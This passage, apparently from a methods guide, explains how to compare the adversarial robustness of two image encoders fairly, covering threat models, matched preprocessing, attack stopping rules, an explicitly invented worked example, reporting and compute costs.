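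An earlier debate shows why such differences should be examined before crediting the training objective. Researchers had widely regarded transformers as more robust than convolutional networks such as ResNets. Çağatan and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Bai and colleagues, *Are Transformers More Robust than CNNs?*, which showed that convolutional networks can be comparably robust with the right training methods. Gupta and colleagues also measured higher robustness in their transformers, but for this reason did not credit the architecture. *Battle of the Backbones*, a 2023 benchmark of pretrained models on many vision tasks, also suggests that training conditions matter. According to Çağatan and colleagues, it found that supervised convolutional networks still performed best on most measures, while self-supervised encoders were competitive under equivalent conditions.

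### Which comparisons hold up

The evidence supports only some narrow claims about published ResNet-50 models on ImageNet, not a general ranking of self-supervised and supervised training. SimCLR and SwAV are probably less robust than the supervised network at 0.25/255, since they trail it in both papers and under every FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack test at that budget. BYOL and the supervised network are close, and a slightly stronger attack could reverse their order.

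The evidence for greater robustness than the supervised network is strongest for MoCo v3, which led by 7.2 points under PGD. That lead is provisional until MoCo v3 is tested with AutoAttack, because BYOL's lead shrank by almost three quarters when AutoAttack replaced PGD. Even if the lead holds, it comes from one set of weights trained for 1,000 epochs. Attributing it to self-supervision would require comparing several supervised and self-supervised ResNet-50 models trained with the same augmentation and for the same number of epochs, using attack budgets at which neither group's accuracy is close to zero.

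## How should a full comparison of two encoders be run and reported?

When comparing two encoders, it is safer to make the decisions about the comparison in a fixed order and to write down nearly all of them before attacking the test images. A researcher who decides how to compare the encoders only after seeing the results can keep strengthening the attack until the preferred encoder is ahead.

| Step | Decision | When to fix it |
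|---|---|---|
| 1. State the question | The task, the exact weights, and whether to compare encoders alone, encoders with heads or fine-tuned systems | Before any attack |
| 2. Fix the threat model | The norm, the main budget and what the attacker knows | Before attacking the test images |
| 3. Match the inputs | The test images, their crop and the size at which the attacker alters them | Before any attack |
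| 4. Train the heads | The labelled data, the settings to try and the random seeds | Before any attack, using clean accuracy only |
| 5. Choose the attacks | The starting set and the planned additions | Before attacking the test images |
| 6. Check the attacks | The checks and what counts as failing them | Before attacking the test images |
| 7. Strengthen the attacks | The stopping rule and the most effort the budget allows | Before attacking the test images |
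| 8. Score the models | One main score | Before attacking the test images |
| 9. Test the difference | The smallest gap worth reporting and the statistical test | Before attacking the test images |
| 10. Word the claim | What the results support | After the results |

The first step has to name the task because, as Kowalczuk and colleagues found, a ranking for classification may not hold for segmentation.

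A few hundred pilot images, kept out of the final test, help with finding bugs and choosing a budget. Huang, Zhang and colleagues compared 42 frozen encoders with linear heads in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026), and chose budgets that kept the models' scores under a short attack away from the extremes. Choosing the budget on pilot images stops the researcher from picking one that favours a particular encoder on the test set.

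Researchers can't plan every adaptive attack in advance, because the design of later attacks depends on how the first ones fail. They should run any attack they add on both models and list it in the report as an addition.

### Two published checklists

Wang and colleagues set conditions for ranking a group of models fairly. Carlini and colleagues wrote their checklist for testing a single defence.

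| | Wang and colleagues | Carlini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task and scoring rule | The same for every model | Score attacks image by image |
| Norm and budget | The same for every model | State a threat model, and compare defences only under the same one |
| Test images | The same for every model | No explicit item |
| Type of output | Compatible, so that one scoring rule fits all models | No explicit item |
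| Attack settings | The same for every model | The strongest attacks for each model, including adaptive ones |
| Convergence and other checks | Not a condition | Required |
| Clean accuracy | Not a condition | Report it |
| Settings, code and weights | Not a condition | Report the settings and release the rest |

Wang and colleagues' conditions ensure that the scores measure the same thing, but not that the attacks are strong. Their main reference attack is PGD with 50 steps from a single starting point, although Carlini and colleagues recommend trying at least ten starting points. A comparison needs to follow both Wang's conditions and Carlini's recommendations. The two conflict only over attack settings, and we can resolve this by running the same set of attacks on both models and scoring each model by its worst result on each example.

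Wang and colleagues also attack only images that every model classifies correctly, which leaves 513 to 686 of the 1,000 images, depending on the group. For two encoders, it is better to keep all the images and report results separately for those that both classify correctly.

Neither list covers how to train heads or match image sizes. Carlini and colleagues also warn that their checklist is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation.

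### Matching the inputs

Before an image reaches an encoder, software usually crops and resizes it, then normalises it by subtracting a mean from each colour value and dividing by a standard deviation. These steps often differ between encoders, so the same budget can correspond to perturbations of different sizes.

The researcher should set the budget in raw pixel values, before normalisation. Suppose one encoder's software divides red values by 0.229 and another's divides them by 0.5. An attack that applies a budget of 4/255 after normalisation can change the first encoder's raw red values by only 0.92/255, but the second's by 2/255. The second encoder faces more than twice the budget, although both results would be reported as 4/255. The attack should also keep every raw value between 0 and 1, so that the result is a valid image.

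Resizing belongs inside the attacked model. Let $x$ be the image as the attacker submits it, $r$ the resizing step, $n$ the normalisation, $f$ the encoder and $h$ the head. The model under attack is then

$$F(x+\delta) = h\big(f(n(r(x+\delta)))\big), \qquad \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon$$

The usual resizing methods are differentiable, so PGD can compute gradients through them. Each encoder has its own $r$ and $n$, but the attacker alters the same image within the same budget for both.

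If the researcher resizes the images first and attacks the result, resolution changes the problem. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255 allows an $\ell_2$ change of about 6.1 at 224 × 224 pixels, but 12.2 at 448 × 448, which has four times as many values. The effect on a comparison depends on the norm:

- **With an $\ell_\infty$ budget**, the encoder with larger inputs is at a disadvantage. Bilinear enlargement makes each new pixel a weighted average of old ones, so a perturbation of the small image stays within the budget when enlarged. An attacker who works on the enlarged image can use all of those perturbations and finer ones too.
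- **With an $\ell_2$ budget**, the encoder with larger inputs has an advantage. Copying each pixel into a block of four doubles the perturbation's $\ell_2$ length, so a fixed budget at 448 × 448 allows only about half the change per pixel.

The common image size should be the size that real users or attackers would submit. If a service receives photographs of 448 × 448 pixels, the attacker should alter them at that size, even if one encoder then shrinks them.

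Both encoders should also receive the same part of each photograph. A common procedure resizes a square photograph to 256 × 256 and keeps the central 224 × 224, which discards 23% of its area. If one encoder receives this crop and the other receives the whole photograph, only the second is exposed to changes near the edge. The researcher should therefore crop once, before the attack. This may lower the clean accuracy of an encoder whose developers used another crop, and the researcher should report the size of any drop.

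Leaderboards sometimes match models less strictly. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) let ImageNet models keep their own preprocessing and apply an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255 at every input size, though they concede that this does not make the attacks fully comparable. This is practical for a large collection of finished models, but a comparison of two encoders can avoid the problem.

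Two quick tests catch most mistakes. First, the complete model should reproduce its expected clean accuracy with the encoder's standard crop and no perturbation. Second, after the attack, no raw pixel of the submitted image should differ from the original by more than the perturbation budget.

### Heads and attacks

For a comparison with linear heads, both encoders should get the same labelled images and the same range of head settings. The researcher picks the best setting for each encoder by its clean accuracy on separate validation images. Huang and colleagues instead used one learning rate and one training length for all 42 encoders, which is simpler but may suit some better than others.

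AutoAttack is a sensible starting set of attacks for encoders with ordinary heads. RobustBench uses it only for models that have useful gradients, give the same output each time for the same image and don't run an optimisation loop to classify it. A model that fails any of these conditions needs a different or adaptive attack. For example, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) used the randomised version of AutoAttack on MAE because MAE's encoding was random.

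The researcher should then add representation attacks and run the diagnostic checks on both models. If a check fails on one model, the researcher should repair the attack and run it on both.

### When to stop strengthening the attack

A fixed number of attack steps can be enough for one encoder and far too few for another. Huang and colleagues increased PGD from 10 to 200 steps, with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.25 and five starts for each of two step sizes. The share of correctly classified images that survived the attack fell from 60.1% to 8.4% for ViT-B/16, a supervised transformer, but by 2.0 points for a small DINO transformer. Of the 42 encoders, 17 lost at least 20 points.

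The stopping rule should therefore depend on how much the scores are still falling. In each round, the researcher adds the same attacks for both models, combining more steps or starts with something new, such as another loss. Let $U_k(F)$ be model $F$'s per-example worst case over all the attacks up to round $k$. The largest fall in that round is

$$\Delta_k = \max_{F\in\{A,B\}}\big(U_{k-1}(F)-U_k(F)\big)$$

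The researcher stops when $\Delta_k$ has been below a threshold $t$ for two consecutive rounds. A reasonable $t$ is a quarter of the smallest gap worth reporting. If only one model's accuracy is still falling, both models get another round. The rule doesn't depend on which model is ahead, so the researcher can't use it to stop when the result is convenient.

If the computing budget runs out before the rule is met, the report should give the latest scores as upper bounds and not rank the models. If the rule is met and one model leads by enough to support a claim, that model should be attacked for one more round. If that round reverses the order, the other model should also be attacked for one more round.

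Attacks may not have converged even after two quiet rounds. Huang and colleagues examined selected groups of images that had survived 200 steps on five encoders, and 97 of the 980 images failed at 500 steps. They chose these encoders to cover a wide range of behaviour, so the figure isn't typical, but it shows why doubling the steps once may not be enough. Each round also needs a new kind of attack, because more steps can't fix a badly chosen loss.

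### An invented comparison from start to finish

Alder and Birch are invented encoders with made-up results. Both are transformers with adversarial pretraining. Alder takes images of 224 × 224 pixels and Birch takes 448 × 448. A developer wants to know which gives the more robust classifier when combined with a linear head.

The developer's service receives 224 × 224 pixel images, so the attacker alters them at that size, and Birch's software enlarges them inside the attacked model. The threat model is white-box, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255. The developer trains one linear head per encoder on the same clean images and sets aside 2,000 test images. The smallest gap worth reporting is 2 points, so the stopping threshold is 0.5 points.

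Clean accuracy is 78% for Alder and 75% for Birch. A 20-step PGD attack lowers these to 31% and 24%. Under attack, Alder alone is right on 260 images and Birch alone on 120, so the paired 95% interval for Alder's lead is 5.1 to 8.9 points. The interval excludes zero, but it doesn't account for the possibility that the attack is weak.

| Round | Attacks added for both models | Alder | Birch | Largest fall |
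|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | PGD, 20 steps, one start | 31.0% | 24.0% | – |
| 1 | AutoAttack | 25.0% | 23.4% | 6.0 points |
| 2 | Two losses with 200 steps and five starts; representation attacks on the class token, the patch tokens and both | 22.6% | 23.2% | 2.4 points |
| 3 | The same two losses with 400 steps and five starts; images that fool the other model | 22.2% | 23.1% | 0.4 points |
| 4 | A third loss with 400 steps and five starts; Square Attack with 20,000 queries | 22.0% | 23.0% | 0.2 points |

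The developer stops after round 4. The 20-step attack overestimated Alder's robustness by at least 9 points and Birch's by at least 1, which explains Alder's early lead.

Alder alone is now right on 140 images and Birch alone on 160. McNemar's test gives a $p$-value of about 0.25, and the interval for Birch's lead is −0.7 to 2.7 points. The developer may publish this sentence:

> We compared Alder and Birch on 2,000 test images, using linear heads trained on clean images and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255 set at 224 × 224 pixels. Under our strongest attacks, Alder's accuracy was 22.0% and Birch's was 23.0%. Both figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy. We found no reliable difference in a paired test, with Birch ahead by 1.0 point (95% interval −0.7 to 2.7).

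The evidence does not support either of these sentences:

- **"Alder is more robust than Birch, with 31% accuracy under attack against 24%."** Stronger attacks removed the whole gap.
- **"Alder and Birch are equally robust."** The interval still allows Birch a lead of more than 2 points, and a new attack could affect one model more than the other.

The developer can still choose Alder for its higher clean accuracy, since the test gives no good reason to prefer Birch under attack.

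### What to report and release

A reader should be able to check the claim from one table. For the invented pair, it might look like this:

| Item | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | File name and checksum | File name and checksum |
| Encoder's input size | 224 × 224 | 448 × 448 |
| Image altered by the attacker | 224 × 224, same crop | 224 × 224, same crop |
| Threat model | White-box, $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 in raw pixels | Same |
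| Head | Linear, clean images, one seed | Same |
| Clean accuracy | 78.0% | 75.0% |
| Accuracy under all attacks combined | 22.0% | 23.0% |
| Fall in the last two rounds | 0.4 and 0.2 points | 0.1 and 0.1 points |
| Images only this model gets right under attack | 140 | 160 |

The report should also give the accuracy curve over several budgets, list each attack with its settings, and explain how the researcher chose them. Carlini and colleagues prefer a short table of varied, well-tuned attacks to a long one of similar attacks. If a comparison includes a published score that a later attack has lowered, they advise using the lower figure.

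The researcher should release:

- the code, including all preprocessing, with a single command that classifies an image;
- the weights of both encoders and both heads;
- the identifiers of the test images, as RobustBench does for its 5,000 ImageNet images;
- the result of every attack on every image;
- the successful adversarial images, stored without rounding to whole brightness steps;
- the dated plan, with any later changes.

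Anyone can confirm the upper bounds by running one forward pass on each adversarial image. At 224 × 224 pixels, 2,000 of these images take up about 1.2 GB in 32-bit format. Released code also makes it easier for others to try stronger attacks. According to Carlini and colleagues, Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long reimplementing the ICLR 2018 defences as evaluating their security. Croce and colleagues invite outside attacks on the models in RobustBench and show the lowest known accuracy next to AutoAttack's.

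### Cost, and what to drop first

Each PGD step needs a forward pass to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute the gradient. With the weights fixed, the two passes take about the same amount of compute. Once an attack makes the model misclassify an image, that image needs no further attacks, and AutoAttack likewise runs its next attack only on the images still classified correctly. The table shows the estimated compute for Alder, assuming 100 steps for each run of APGD and FAB.

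| Stage | Forward passes per image | Backward passes per image | Images attacked | Total passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 20 | 20 | 1,560 | 0.06 million |
| Round 1, APGD-CE | 100 | 100 | 620 | 0.12 million |
| Round 1, rest of AutoAttack | 6,800 | 1,800 | about 510 | 4.4 million |
| Round 2 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 500 | 5.0 million |
| Round 3 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 452 | 3.6 million |
| Round 4 | 22,000 | 2,000 | 444 | 10.7 million |

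The total is about 24 million passes. Huang and colleagues report 2.15 GPU-hours for their 10-step attack on all 42 encoders and 41.03 for the 200-step attack. An appendix gives the same figures as the range for a single encoder, but they are more plausible as totals, because they then imply about 1,000 passes per second on a modern data-centre GPU for both attacks. At that speed, testing Alder takes almost 7 GPU-hours. Birch processes four times as many pixels, so it needs at least 27. Equal effort should mean equal steps, starts and queries, because with equal GPU-hours the attack on Birch would be much weaker.

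When compute is limited, the full set of attacks at secondary budgets should be cut first. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) used AutoAttack at its main budget and 100-step PGD, which needs less compute, for the curve over many budgets. Square Attack should be reduced next, since it accounts for almost half of Alder's total. The long run in round 4 could use a random sample of 200 surviving images from each model. If it fools none of them, it would probably fool fewer than 1.5% of all survivors, or about 0.3 points of accuracy.

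After that, the researcher can use fewer test images, chosen at random in advance. Halving the number to 1,000 halves the computation and widens the interval for Birch's lead from about ±1.7 to ±2.4 points. The interval shows readers how much precision was lost. They have no such measure of the failures a weaker attack missed, so the researcher should cut steps, starts and the variety of attacks last.

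With many encoders, a short attack can help decide which to test thoroughly first. Huang and colleagues measure each image's margin, the correct class's logit minus that of its closest rival. They then compute a quantity called drift:

$$\rho = \frac{D_{\mathrm{PGD}} - D_{\mathrm{FGSM}}}{L}$$

$D_{\mathrm{PGD}}$ and $D_{\mathrm{FGSM}}$ are the drops in margin from PGD and a one-step attack, and $L$ is the largest drop that the gradient at the clean image predicts within the budget. If the gradient predicts a drop of 4, the one-step attack achieves 1 and PGD achieves 3, the drift is $(3 - 1)/4 = 0.5$. A large drift means that repeated steps lower the margin much more than one step does, so adding more steps may lower it further.

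Across the 42 encoders, the median drift after 10 steps had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the loss in survival between 10 and 200 steps, while the survival rate after 10 steps had a correlation of almost exactly zero with that loss. If the researchers could run the 200-step attack on only 11 encoders, choosing those with the largest drift would find 11 of the 17 that lost at least 20 points. Choosing those with the highest survival rates would find 5, about as many as choosing at random. Because choosing by drift would still miss six, low drift does not justify skipping the full set of attacks on an encoder in the final comparison.
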